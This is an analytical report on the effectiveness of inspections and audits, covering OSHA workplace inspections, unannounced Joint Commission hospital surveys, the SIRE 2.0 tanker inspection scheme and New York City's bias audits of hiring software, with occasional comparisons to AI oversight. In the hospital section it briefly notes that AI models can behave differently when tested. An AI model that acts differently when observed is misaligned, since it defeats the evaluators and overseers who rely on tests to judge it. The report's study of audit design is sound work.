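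Penalty size is a less convincing explanation. Roughly three-quarters of the inspections that Li and Singleton studied led to a citation, but a fine of a few thousand dollars is small for a large employer. None of these studies assigned fines at random, so they cannot show whether larger fines would have worked better.

Under-reporting of injuries is a more serious problem. Michaels, a former head of OSHA, told a House committee that official statisticians believe their national survey of employers captures between 40% and 70% of work injuries. If employers always hide the same share, the estimated percentage effect of an inspection will still be about right. The estimate will be wrong if inspections change the share of injuries that employers report. Some employers may keep better records after an inspection, while others may hide injuries to avoid another inspection.

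The federal studies are more exposed to this problem than the California study because they relied on what employers told OSHA. Li and Singleton doubt that it explains their result because employers reported their rates before OSHA set the threshold, inspectors checked past records, and repeat inspections seldom led to citations for poor record-keeping. These arguments are reasonable, but the fall in serious cases without a clear fall in total cases could still mean either that injuries became milder, as Li and Singleton suggest, or that employers recorded borderline cases as less serious.

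### Effects on workplaces that inspectors did not visit

Inspections could prevent many more injuries if employers also responded to visits elsewhere. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used the federal inspection lottery to test for this effect. One more inspection at a company with several sites reduced the rate of injuries involving days away from work at its other sites by 2.2% over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region.

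Companies have good reason to apply what they learn from an inspection across their sites. OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat offence if it has cited another of the company's sites under the same rule within three years. Managers may also change a procedure throughout the company after a citation. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on other nearby firms, perhaps because those firms seldom hear about a routine inspection.

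In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared cases just above and just below this cutoff, which were otherwise similar. Publicising one facility's violations seems to have led others to comply better and have fewer injuries. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, put the improvement in compliance at 73%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

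The 210 figure is less certain than the finding that publicity helps. Johnson told Safety+Health that it rested on some assumptions, and it depends on how many similar facilities lie within about 31 miles. Johnson (2022) found larger effects where local newspapers were strong, and much larger ones where more workers belonged to unions. The union result fits evidence in the original study that employers feared a costly reaction from their workers. An agency could not expect the same effect where workers have little power or where no local outlet reports the news.

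Press releases also can't replace inspections, because inspectors must first find the violations. Tying publicity to a fixed threshold could make some inspectors reluctant to record violations, as happened with restaurant grades.

### Choosing where to inspect

OSHA's targeting programme relied on old information. The 2008 inspection list, for instance, used injury rates from 2006, so a firm might have been listed for an exceptionally bad year that was already over. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone also sends inspectors to many compliant firms and misses dangerous ones that under-report or have so far been lucky.

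Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to test other ways of choosing which workplaces to inspect. Their models predicted either how many injuries each workplace would have or how many an inspection would prevent there. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most, and nearly that many by choosing those with the most predicted injuries. Either approach could have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

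These are estimates of what OSHA might have achieved, since nobody has tested the new rules in a field experiment. But the researchers also trained their models on lists from 2001 to 2006, applied them to later lists, and got similar results, so the gains do not depend on information OSHA would have lacked. Targeting by predicted injuries may be more practical, because it achieves most of the benefit without requiring OSHA to estimate how each employer would respond.

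Better targeting matters because inspections are scarce. Federal and state agencies carried out nearly 97,000 in 2006 and about 79,000 a decade later (federal inspections in fiscal year 2015 plus state inspections in 2016). *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that the agencies inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee. This is presumably an annual rate, so if agencies chose workplaces without regard to risk, each could expect a visit less than once a century.

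California has also struggled to respond to complaints. The California State Auditor reviewed 60 Cal/OSHA case files from fiscal years 2019–20 to 2023–24 and found that the agency's staffing levels and procedures could weaken protection for workers. In 30 of the files, the agency had to decide whether to visit a workplace after a complaint. The auditors questioned its reasons for not visiting in nine of those cases, and they thought a visit might have helped in at least five others where the agency had followed its policy. When inspectors are this scarce, a random inspection may leave no one available to visit a workplace that drew a complaint. The lottery studies did not measure how many injuries a visit prompted by a complaint would prevent.

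## Unannounced hospital surveys in the United States

Unannounced inspections of American hospitals appear to slightly reduce deaths among patients admitted that week, but the improvement ends when the inspectors leave. By contrast, a single safety inspection in California seems to have reduced injuries for at least five years.

### How accreditation works

To be paid by Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, a hospital needs approval from a state agency or a recognised private accreditor. About 75% of hospital organisations pay for private accreditation, according to Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*. The Joint Commission, a non-profit, has more than 80% of that market. Accreditors tend to advise hospitals on preparing for inspections. Privately accredited hospitals choose and pay their inspectors,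 as factories did in Gujarat, but the accreditor must also keep the government's approval.

Every 18 to 36 months, a Joint Commission team arrives at a hospital without warning for an inspection, called a survey, that lasts about a week. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article for Harvard Medical School, describes surveyors watching how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep clinical notes, among many other routines. Lam and colleagues note that accreditors focus more on a hospital's facilities and procedures than on how its patients fare.

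A hospital that does badly may face penalties, lose its accreditation or, in extreme cases, close, but this rarely happens. Michael Barnett, a physician who has studied the surveys, put the pass rate above 98% in *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*, a STAT report carried by Fox News. A pass is therefore weak evidence of compliance. Suppose one hospital in ten is non-compliant. Even if only non-compliant hospitals failed, a pass would raise the probability of compliance from 90% to only about 92%.

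Hospitals can roughly predict when their next survey will come. They can expect no routine visit for the first 18 months after a survey, and a hospital that has waited 33 months knows that surveyors should come within the next three. Once surveyors arrive, managers quickly alert the staff and many hospitals hold training sessions, so a ward that surveyors reach on Thursday may have had three days to prepare.

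### Deaths during survey weeks

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission surveyed between 2008 and 2012. It compared 244,787 patients admitted during survey weeks with 1,462,339 admitted in the three weeks before and after. Patients don't know when surveyors will come, so those admitted in a survey week should be similar to those admitted in the surrounding weeks. The outcome was death within 30 days of admission.

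| | Deaths, other weeks | Deaths, survey weeks | Adjusted difference, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 | −0.74 to −0.03 |

The adjusted differences account for patients' social and medical characteristics. Across all hospitals, the estimate is about one fewer death per 800 admissions, with a confidence interval of one per 450 to one per 10,000. The interval for major teaching hospitals includes the estimate for all hospitals, so chance may explain part of their larger improvement.

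The researchers checked whether hospitals had treated healthier patients during the survey. Patients' characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures were nearly the same in both periods, as were the number of admissions and the length of stay. Nursing homes, by contrast, admitted fewer patients and sent more to hospital on inspection days. Barnett and colleagues also recalculated the result for 1,000 random rearrangements of the survey dates. The actual fall in mortality was larger than the change in 99.5% of them, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

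The researchers found no significant change in their secondary outcomes, which were infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital, and two government measures of patient safety. Miller mentions a small drop in preventable complications after surgery, but the researchers did not count it as significant. Some of these events are uncommon, so the study may have missed modest improvements. Still, surveys routinely cover hand-washing and infection control, and the infection data do not suggest that better hygiene explains the lower mortality.

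### Better care, or an unusual week

The study supports two conclusions that are in tension. The first is that observation can improve care. Mortality fell at the start of the survey week, and the surveyors' arrival had little to do with which patients came in. Anupam Jena, the study's senior author, told Miller that a visit is "an enormous fire drill" and that the distraction might well have harmed patients instead.

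The other conclusion is that surveyors see the hospital in an unusual week. HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections* reports that mortality was stable before the visit and returned to its earlier level afterwards. If surveyors had taught staff something that saved lives, or made the hospital repair a dangerous fault, some of the benefit should have lasted. Barnett told STAT that a survey does not really measure a hospital's quality: "You're measuring the capacity of the hospital to mobilize the troops."

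Inspections are harder to interpret when people behave differently under observation, and evaluators have the same problem with AI models that behave differently when tested. The mortality figures can't show how much better a hospital looks in a survey report than on ordinary days, because surveyors grade procedures. Staff might wash their hands far more often than usual during a survey while mortality barely changed, and the study did not measure hand-washing on ordinary days. The distortion matters most if some hospitals mobilise staff better than others. Jena said that teaching hospitals have the most to lose and the resources to alert staff throughout the building. If so, surveys may make them look better than small hospitals with the same everyday standards.

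The study also can't show whether the prospect of a survey keeps hospitals careful all year. A permanent benefit would lower mortality equally in all seven weeks, so the comparison would miss it. Mortality was stable in the three weeks before the visit, which suggests that hospitals were not improving week by week as they guessed that it was near. However, three weeks is too short to reveal a gradual improvement over the 18 months in which surveyors might come.

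Improvements may have lasted in California but not in hospitals because the inspectors look for different kinds of fault. Once an employer fits a guard to a saw, the guard protects workers without further effort, whereas a nurse has to check each dose of medicine and may check less carefully when nobody is watching.

We don't know what staff did differently in survey weeks. Barnett and colleagues suggest that closer attention to paperwork may have improved notes and therefore communication between staff. According to Healthcare Dive, they also suggest that staff allow themselves fewer distractions when surveyors are present. The data don't directly support either idea, and AcademyHealth, an organisation for health services researchers, pointed out that the unchanged secondary outcomes don't indicate the cause.

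The finding's practical value depends on the unidentified cause of the drop in deaths. STAT reported that major teaching hospitals would have 3,600 fewer deaths a year if they kept up their survey-week performance. If that figure is based on the estimate of 0.38 percentage points, the confidence interval runs from about 300 to 7,000 deaths. Achieving the reduction would also require staff to stay on alert all year without tiring. Barnett and colleagues instead advised hospitals to note which routines change most during a survey and consider keeping those changes. The Joint Commission endorsed the suggestion and urged hospitals to treat every week as survey week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*. This advice is hard for a hospital to follow if it doesn't know which changes save lives.

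### Whether accreditation predicts better results

Lam and colleagues looked for a lasting difference by comparing 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections. Their data covered more than 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. The figures below are adjusted for differences in patients and hospitals.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
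|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, which is a little stronger than their figures warrant. Because they made four main comparisons, they set a strict threshold for statistical significance, and the difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet it. But that difference is about three times as large as the one Barnett and colleagues found in survey weeks, and it would matter to patients if it were real and caused by accreditation.

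There are good reasons to doubt that accreditation caused the difference. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size and location, but hospitals that choose accreditation may also have more money or better managers. The researchers expected such advantages to make accreditation look better than it is. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars out of five versus 3.2 for the accredited ones.

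Both groups of hospitals were inspected, so the study compares two inspection systems and cannot show what would happen without inspections. State agencies visit every year, more often than the Joint Commission does. The study gives hospitals little reason to think that paying a private accreditor will save more lives than choosing the state's free inspections.

The choice of accreditor also seems to matter little. Mortality from the medical conditions was 10.1% at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and 10.3% at those with other accreditors, a difference that could be due to chance. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compares the Joint Commission's hospitals with those accredited by DNV, which inspects every year. The Joint Commission's hospitals had lower mortality from heart failure, but most other outcomes did not differ significantly. DNV's more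 frequent inspections evidently brought no large advantage, though hospitals that chose DNV may have differed in other ways.

In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) replied to Lam and colleagues by citing a larger body of research, in which 135 of 170 published analyses favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. Pellegrini also argued that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. Those outcomes are a fair test of a particular standard, but patients and Medicare use accreditation as a sign of general quality, and mortality is a reasonable measure of that.

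A large number of favourable studies is weak evidence if many share the same flaw. A South Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020), found fewer deaths from heart attack and stroke after hospitals gained accreditation. It compared the same hospitals before and after, so better treatment over those years could explain some of the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024), which used a comparison group, found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. It also found a rise in hospital deaths that the researchers could not clearly explain.

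Lam and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence from Denmark, where a study of 31 hospitals found lower mortality in those that had met the standards well enough for full accreditation than in those with partial accreditation. A survey may therefore identify better hospitals even if it does not improve them. In the United States, much of that information is lost because nearly every hospital receives the same pass.

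### What controlled studies have found

*External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), a review for the Cochrane network of medical researchers, required studies to have either a comparison group or repeated measurements of outcomes before and after inspections began. Only two studies of healthcare inspection up to June 2015 qualified.

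One study was a randomised trial among 20 public hospitals in South Africa. Over two years, average compliance with the accreditation standards rose from 48% to 78% in the participating hospitals and stayed at 43% in the others. Eight separate quality indicators changed little, with a median effect of 2.4 percentage points, and only one clearly favoured the participating hospitals. Mortality was not reported. Hospitals may have learned to satisfy the list without improving much else, though the trial was small and the reviewers thought it had a very serious risk of bias.

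The other study followed infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, at all acute hospital trusts in England as the government introduced infection-control inspections. Three months later, there were about 100 fewer cases per quarter than expected from the earlier trend. After two years, there were about 70 more than expected. Either difference could have been due to chance. Infections were already falling before the inspections began, and the inspections did not speed up the decline.

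Flodgren and colleagues' review shows how little researchers had tested inspections, which governments and hospitals around the world pay for. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence from both studies as very low, so the review does not prove that inspections fail.

### A shorter list of requirements

In June 2025 the Joint Commission announced that it would remove 714 requirements from its hospital programme, about half of the total, according to FMLink's *The Joint Commission reduces standards by 50%*. It had announced an earlier cut of 400 in 2023. The new list took effect on 1 January 2026 and separates Medicare's conditions from the Joint Commission's own additions, which now fall under 14 "National Performance Goals" such as infection control, staffing and medication management.

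The Joint Commission said it cut more than 700 standards to reduce the burden on hospitals so that clinicians could concentrate on safe, high-quality care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. It described the change as its most significant since 1965. The Commission also made its standards public, which lets patients see what a pass covers, and revised its separate certification programmes to focus on outcome measures, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission streamlines accreditation process, removes over 700 requirements* (2025).

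A shorter list could give surveyors more time to watch staff work, but they can still check some items just by reading documents. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) requires hospitals to have written procedures for test results that need urgent attention. These procedures must define such results, specify who reports them to whom, and set a time limit. The hospital must also evaluate how promptly staff report the results. A surveyor can verify the written procedures by reading them, but would have to follow some actual results from the laboratory to the doctor to know whether the hospital's evaluation is accurate.

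The Joint Commission now also offers hospitals optional support between surveys, partly to promote what the National Quality Forum's *Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation* calls "perpetual survey readiness". If this makes ordinary weeks more like survey weeks, patients could benefit. The support also extends the accreditor's role as adviser to the hospitals it judges, and the Defense Science Board's task force warned against combining those roles in nuclear inspections. Hospitals have worked under the new system for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether it has changed their care or only their preparation for surveys.

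## Tanker inspections and the replacement of the fixed questionnaire

Oil tanker operators request their own inspections, so they know the date, whereas American hospitals can only guess when surveyors will arrive. When the tanker industry overhauled its inspections in September 2024, it still let operators request them but made some of the questions unpredictable.

### Who orders an inspection and who reads it

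Oil companies formed the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), a voluntary association, in 1970 in response to public concern about marine pollution. Its members want to judge a tanker and its crew before they hire the ship, according to *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers*. OCIMF therefore launched the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) in 1993, a database for sharing inspection reports among members.

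The ship's operator asks a "submitting company", an OCIMF member, to commission an inspection. If the company agrees, it assigns an accredited inspector and later reviews the report. The operator then has 14 days to add comments before the report enters the database, where it stays available for 12 months. Other members can buy it for £47, and approved non-members, such as terminal operators and other charterers, for £58. Government bodies that supervise tanker safety get it free. OCIMF counts more than 22,500 reports on over 8,000 vessels in a 12-month period.

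A SIRE report gives no pass or fail grade, so each reader decides by its own criteria whether the ship is acceptable. Participation is voluntary, but Montenegro and Nylund write in *Navigating the Human Factor* that the industry has treated the programme as a "ticket to trade" since it began. A ship with a poor report can lose charters because many potential customers consult the same database.

SIRE reduces the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. An oil company, not the ship's operator, chooses the inspector, and that company may later load its own oil onto the ship. The operator may still pay for the inspection, since OCIMF leaves the two companies to settle the cost by contract. The operator can presumably also choose which oil company to ask, so it still has some room to shop around.

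### What was wrong with the old questionnaire

Until 2024, inspectors answered a Vessel Inspection Questionnaire, whose last version was VIQ7. Because its yes-or-no questions were fixed, an operator could rehearse the whole inspection. INTERTANKO, which represents independent tanker owners, told the Greek shipping publication Naftika Chronika that VIQ7 concentrated on hardware and documents. INTERTANKO said it did not adequately assess how crews applied procedures or why they made errors.

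OCIMF said it wanted to move away from a "snapshot yes/no approach". In earlier guidance, it also discussed closing gaps between how office staff imagine the work and how the crew does it. Meyer and Rowan would have called such a gap decoupling.

Another aim was to cut repeat inspections. The average vessel had about 2.4 a year, and OCIMF hoped that companies would order fewer if they had more confidence in existing reports.

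OCIMF published the replacement questions in January 2022 and planned to start using them that spring, according to MarineLink's *OCIMF Publishes ‘SIRE 2.0 Question Library’* (2022). The new system, SIRE 2.0, did not fully replace VIQ7 until 2 September 2024.

### Four kinds of question

All the questions are public, along with guidance on how crews should prepare and how inspectors should answer. This library runs to 1,600 pages, according to *SIRE 2.0 Initial Experience & Commercial Implications* (2024), a talk on the scheme's commercial effects. For each inspection, software compiles a questionnaire from four kinds of question:

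- Core questions concern the most significant risks on board. The inspector asks them every time, provided they apply to the ship.
- Rotational questions concern lesser risks. An algorithm picks some of them for each inspection in a way that is meant to be unpredictable.
- Campaign questions go into every inspection for a fixed period, in response to an accident or an industry trend.
- Conditional questions depend on what the operator has declared. If it reports that a specialist has audited the ship's navigation, for example, the inspector may have to verify the audit.

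The software compiles the list once the operator declares that its certificates, photographs and answers to a preliminary questionnaire are complete. OCIMF expects this at least 48 hours before the visit, so the inspector has time to prepare.

OCIMF states that the algorithm ignores a ship's past inspection results, so a badly run ship does not get a more searching list of questions. An insurer's briefing, *OCIMF has declared 2 September 2024 as the “go-live” date* (MacCarthy, 2024), instead lists "historical performance" among the factors that shape the questions. The inspector does see any negative observations (deficiencies) from the previous inspection's core questions, and must comment on any that persist. At Aerotest's reactor, by contrast, the NRC closed an item about stuck fuel because the operator had a plan to fix the problem.

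### How a random draw works

Suppose that each inspection independently draws a quarter of the rotational questions. The quarter is an assumption to show the arithmetic and is not OCIMF's figure. The probability that an inspector asks a particular question at least once in n inspections is

P = 1 − (3/4)ⁿ

The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column shows what would happen if the software instead used every question once before repeating any.

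| Inspections | Chance of being asked, independent draws | Chance of being asked, no repeats until all are used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 75% |
| 4 | 68% | 100% |
| 5 | 76% | 100% |

At 2.4 inspections a year, five inspections take about two years. If the questions for each inspection were drawn independently, a particular question would have a 24% chance of not being asked in any of them.

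OCIMF's software checks which questions a ship has had before, so its draws are not independent, but OCIMF says the same rotational question may still come up twice in a row. Avoiding repeats covers the question library sooner. If repeats were impossible, though, a crew would know it could safely forget a question for a while after answering it.

A random draw gives the crew a reason to prepare for every question, even though each inspection covers only part of the list. If a ship has 100 applicable rotational questions and an inspection draws 25, a crew that neglects ten of them has about a 95% chance of facing at least one of those ten. A crew that neglects five has about a 77% chance. The draw also prevents the operator from choosing which rotational subjects the inspector samples, which is one way a sample of records can become misleading.

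Keeping the question library secret would make the questions harder to predict, but crews would not know what standard to meet. Publishing it makes preparation part of the inspection's purpose. If a crew repairs a faulty alarm because an inspector might ask about it, the ship is safer whether or not the question comes up. Memorising an answer to an interview question may do much less good, a problem the US Navy's reactor exams also had.

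Core questions stay predictable because leaving a serious hazard unchecked for two years would be worse than letting the crew know the question in advance. Charterers can also compare ships more easily when every inspector has asked about the same major risks. Advance notice does little harm when the crew must repair a physical fault to satisfy the inspector, but it does more when the crew need only behave well for a day.

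### Equipment, procedures and people

SIRE 2.0 separates findings about hardware, process (procedures) and people. Inspectors examine the ship, watch the crew do its normal work, and interview officers and crew about duties that may not arise during the visit, such as using firefighting equipment. They rate how someone performs or explains a task as exceeding expectations, largely as expected, or falling short. They also choose from a set list of "performance influencing factors", such as custom or a lack of practice, to explain why.

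Recording findings about people separately from findings about process reveals problems that a check of the process alone would miss. One core question covers entry into tanks and other enclosed spaces, where bad air can kill. According to OCIMF's newsletter *Issue 149 July 2025*, about 7% of inspections produced a negative finding about people on this question, and about 4% produced one about process. At least about 3% of inspections therefore found a problem with people but none with the process.

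Direct observation is limited here, as it was at Minot, because the crew usually knows the inspection date days ahead and knows that the inspector is watching. An inspector is more likely to discover that a sailor doesn't know how to test a tank's air than that he knows how but usually skips the test.

The report also relies partly on the operator's own evidence. The crew supplies a standard set of photographs, which it can take at its convenience in the weeks before the visit. The photographs may be up to a year old if the operator considers them still representative. OCIMF has the crew supply them because some ports ban photography. The inspector treats them as claims to check when verifying the ship's condition.

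### Monitoring the inspectors

Inspectors complete the questionnaire on a tablet that logs the time of every interaction and observation and counts their steps. It also records their GPS position when they start, suspend, resume and finish the physical inspection.

These data could reveal that an inspector answered questions about the engine room from the ship's office, but not whether an inspector who walked through the engine room looked at the right valve or recorded the fault he saw. Gujarat's back-checks were a stronger safeguard because a second team repeated the measurement. OCIMF also employs quality assessors, recruited for their seafaring experience, who periodically assess each inspector.

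The log may be most useful at the end of the visit, when the inspector goes through the negative observations with the ship's master. The master may offer more evidence and persuade the inspector to change them. This meeting can correct mistakes, but it also gives the master a chance to pressure the inspector, since charters depend on the result. The software records every change, so OCIMF could look for inspectors who often soften their findings after meeting the master. It could also use the time stamps to test whether inspectors find fewer problems as they tire, as Ibanez and Toffel did with food inspectors.

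### Fewer negative observations than expected

Before the launch, operators feared a sharp rise in findings. MarineLink's *Increased Findings Expected with SIRE 2.0* reported that inspectors typically found two to four issues per ship, that five or six were enough to worry charterers, and that the new system might produce 20 to 30.

INTERTANKO collected more than 7,200 inspection reports from 108 member companies in 2025, covering over 3,000 ships. It told Naftika Chronika that the average number of negative observations per inspection fell from 6.33 in late 2024 to 5.24 in 2025. The sample is large, equal to about a third of the 22,000 inspections that Ship Management International's *SIRE 2.0* (2025) counts in the scheme's first year. But it includes only INTERTANKO members that chose to upload their reports, and these companies may be better run than the rest.

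INTERTANKO says negative observations on core questions fell by 35–40% over 2025. Total negative observations fell by about 17% between late 2024 and 2025, a different period, so the figures are not strictly comparable. If the pattern is real, crews improved most on the questions they could predict. They may have dealt with the most serious risks first, as OCIMF would want, or learned the answers to questions that inspectors were certain to ask. Changes in what inspectors were willing to record could also have contributed.

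Maritime Trainer's *SIRE 2.0 Analysis* gives more detail from the same INTERTANKO data. Human factors accounted for 37% of all negative observations. The safety management chapter produced 37.8% of the total, more than any other chapter. Inspectors attributed about a third of the errors to "custom and practice", meaning that the crew followed its own habits instead of the company's procedures. Maritime Trainer sells courses on human factors, so it has an interest in stressing them, but its headline figures match INTERTANKO's. The findings suggest that the new format lets inspectors record decoupling, which the old one largely failed to capture.

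Positive observations, which inspectors record when someone performs or explains a task better than expected, rose from an average of 0.27 per inspection to 0.88. Crews may have improved, or inspectors may have become used to a new option.

### Complaints about workload and consistency

An outside agency surveyed 1,089 users for OCIMF in April and May 2025. Users in all groups complained that inspectors recorded the same problem several times under different questions, which lengthened reports and misrepresented the risk. They also said the guidance was too long and sometimes contradictory, and that tablets froze. Only half of the inspectors rated the tablet good or very good.

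OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Programme Survey 2024/25* found more favourable views on accuracy. About 62% of submitting companies agreed that reports accurately describe a ship's safety and standards, as did 82% of the other companies that read them. The 82% figure deserves little weight because the published percentages imply that only 17 companies in that group answered. Among vessel operators, 67% said the reports reflected the condition of their ships and 69% considered the inspectors impartial.

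Respondents felt that SIRE 2.0 led to more repeat inspections than the old system had, although one of the programme's aims was to reduce them. This is based on opinion rather than a count of inspections, but if it is right, oil companies do not yet trust one another's reports as much as OCIMF had hoped.

INTERTANKO considers the change largely positive and says it has reduced differences between inspectors and regions, but it gave no figures. It also told Naftika Chronika that the administrative burden had not yet reached a sustainable balance. OCIMF could test consistency by comparing what different inspectors record on the same ship a few weeks apart.

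OCIMF acknowledges in its guidance that a single question can produce negative observations about equipment, procedure and people, and that one observation can lead to others under different questions. It asks readers to consider the nature of the observations rather than count them. It also points out that each inspection has fewer questions than before, so inspectors can examine each subject more closely. OCIMF says it is reviewing users' suggestions from the survey. In written replies relayed by BIMCO's *Tanker Safety Network 001* (2025), it said it was considering improvements to the software that inspectors and operators use.

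Charterers may still count negative observations, because numbers are easy to compare. OCIMF does not plan to publish statistics for ranking these observations. Its rules also forbid users to share reports outside authorised channels, partly to avoid breaches of competition law, so the public can read the full questionnaire but not the completed reports.

### Whether ships have become safer

No outcome measure yet shows that SIRE 2.0 has made tankers safer. ITOPF (2026), an organisation that tracks tanker spills, recorded six spills of more than seven tonnes in 2025. This decade has averaged seven a year, slightly more than the 2010s average of 6.3. The amount of oil spilled fell from about 10,000 tonnes in 2024 to 4,000 in 2025, but one large accident can change the annual total.

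Spills are now too rare for a modest improvement to show quickly. If the true average stayed at seven a year, chance would produce between three and twelve spills in about 19 years out of 20. The six spills in 2025 are equally consistent with no effect from the new inspections and with a useful reduction. OCIMF also withdrew the old questionnaire for all tankers on the same day, so no ships remained on it for comparison.

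Data from port state control, in which governments inspect visiting ships, are also inconclusive. RISK4SEA's *PSI Intelligence* (2026) reports 1.92 deficiencies per tanker inspection in July 2026, compared with a 36-month baseline of 1.63. The share of inspections that led to a ship's detention was 1.68%, below the baseline of 2.31%. July's detention rate is based on only 14 detentions, and the baseline presumably includes nearly two years under SIRE 2.0, so neither difference is much evidence of the new programme's effect. Researchers could learn more by checking whether ships with good SIRE reports later do better in port inspections and have fewer accidents, but OCIMF's list of permitted readers does not include researchers.

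## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring software, but the software does not have to pass. The law relies on pressure from the people who read the audits. Tanker inspections rely on similar pressure, since an oil company that dislikes a tanker's report can hire another ship. The bias audits are intended for job applicants, who have less choice than an oil company and often cannot find the report.

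### What the law requires

The city council passed the law in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to screen people for hiring or promotion. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that condition only if the employer does one of three things with its score or ranking:

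1. relies on it alone
2. gives it more weight than any other criterion
3. uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview is normally exempt, so one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not.

According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer that uses a covered tool must have had it audited within the past year, publish information about the audit, and notify candidates or employees. The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the outcome, but there is still a conflict of interest because the employer hires and pays the auditor. Vendors build and lease most of these tools but are not required to obtain an audit, mainly because the city has no authority over companies based elsewhere.

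Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year at the top rate would cost $547,500, but the law does not specify whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. It starts from each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is then

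impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a job. The tool advances 400 of the men, or 40%, and 140 of the women, or 28%. The impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70, and for men it is 1. If women had advanced at the same rate as men, 60 more of them would have reached the next stage.

Federal agencies that enforce discrimination law use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.70 would therefore invite scrutiny, although an employer might still justify it, for example by showing that the test is relevant to the job. An employer with a ratio above 0.80 may still be breaking the law.

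Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP has confirmed that an employer does not have to act on the audit, even if it shows disparate impact. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 and keeps using the tool has complied with this law, though it may be breaking others.

Publishing a bad result therefore gives federal regulators and applicants' lawyers evidence to use against the employer. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine, but from an agency that relies on complaints. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may advise their clients to withhold the audit for this reason. If the law set a pass mark, auditors would be tempted to report results that barely met it, as auditors in Gujarat did when they reported pollution readings just inside the legal limit.

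### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues counted 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

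These figures do not mean that the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might:

- use no such tool
- use one without having heard of the law
- have decided that its tool is exempt
- still be looking for an auditor
- have obtained an audit and withheld it
- send its notices to applicants by email or post
- have posted the documents where the students did not find them.

Some of these are breaches, but an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those that were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

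Under Local Law 144, employers largely decide whether they have anything to audit, so a missing report is not the clear warning it would be in other inspection regimes. A restaurant, for example, cannot exempt itself from hygiene inspections. Audit laws for frontier AI developers could share this weakness if they let developers decide what is covered.

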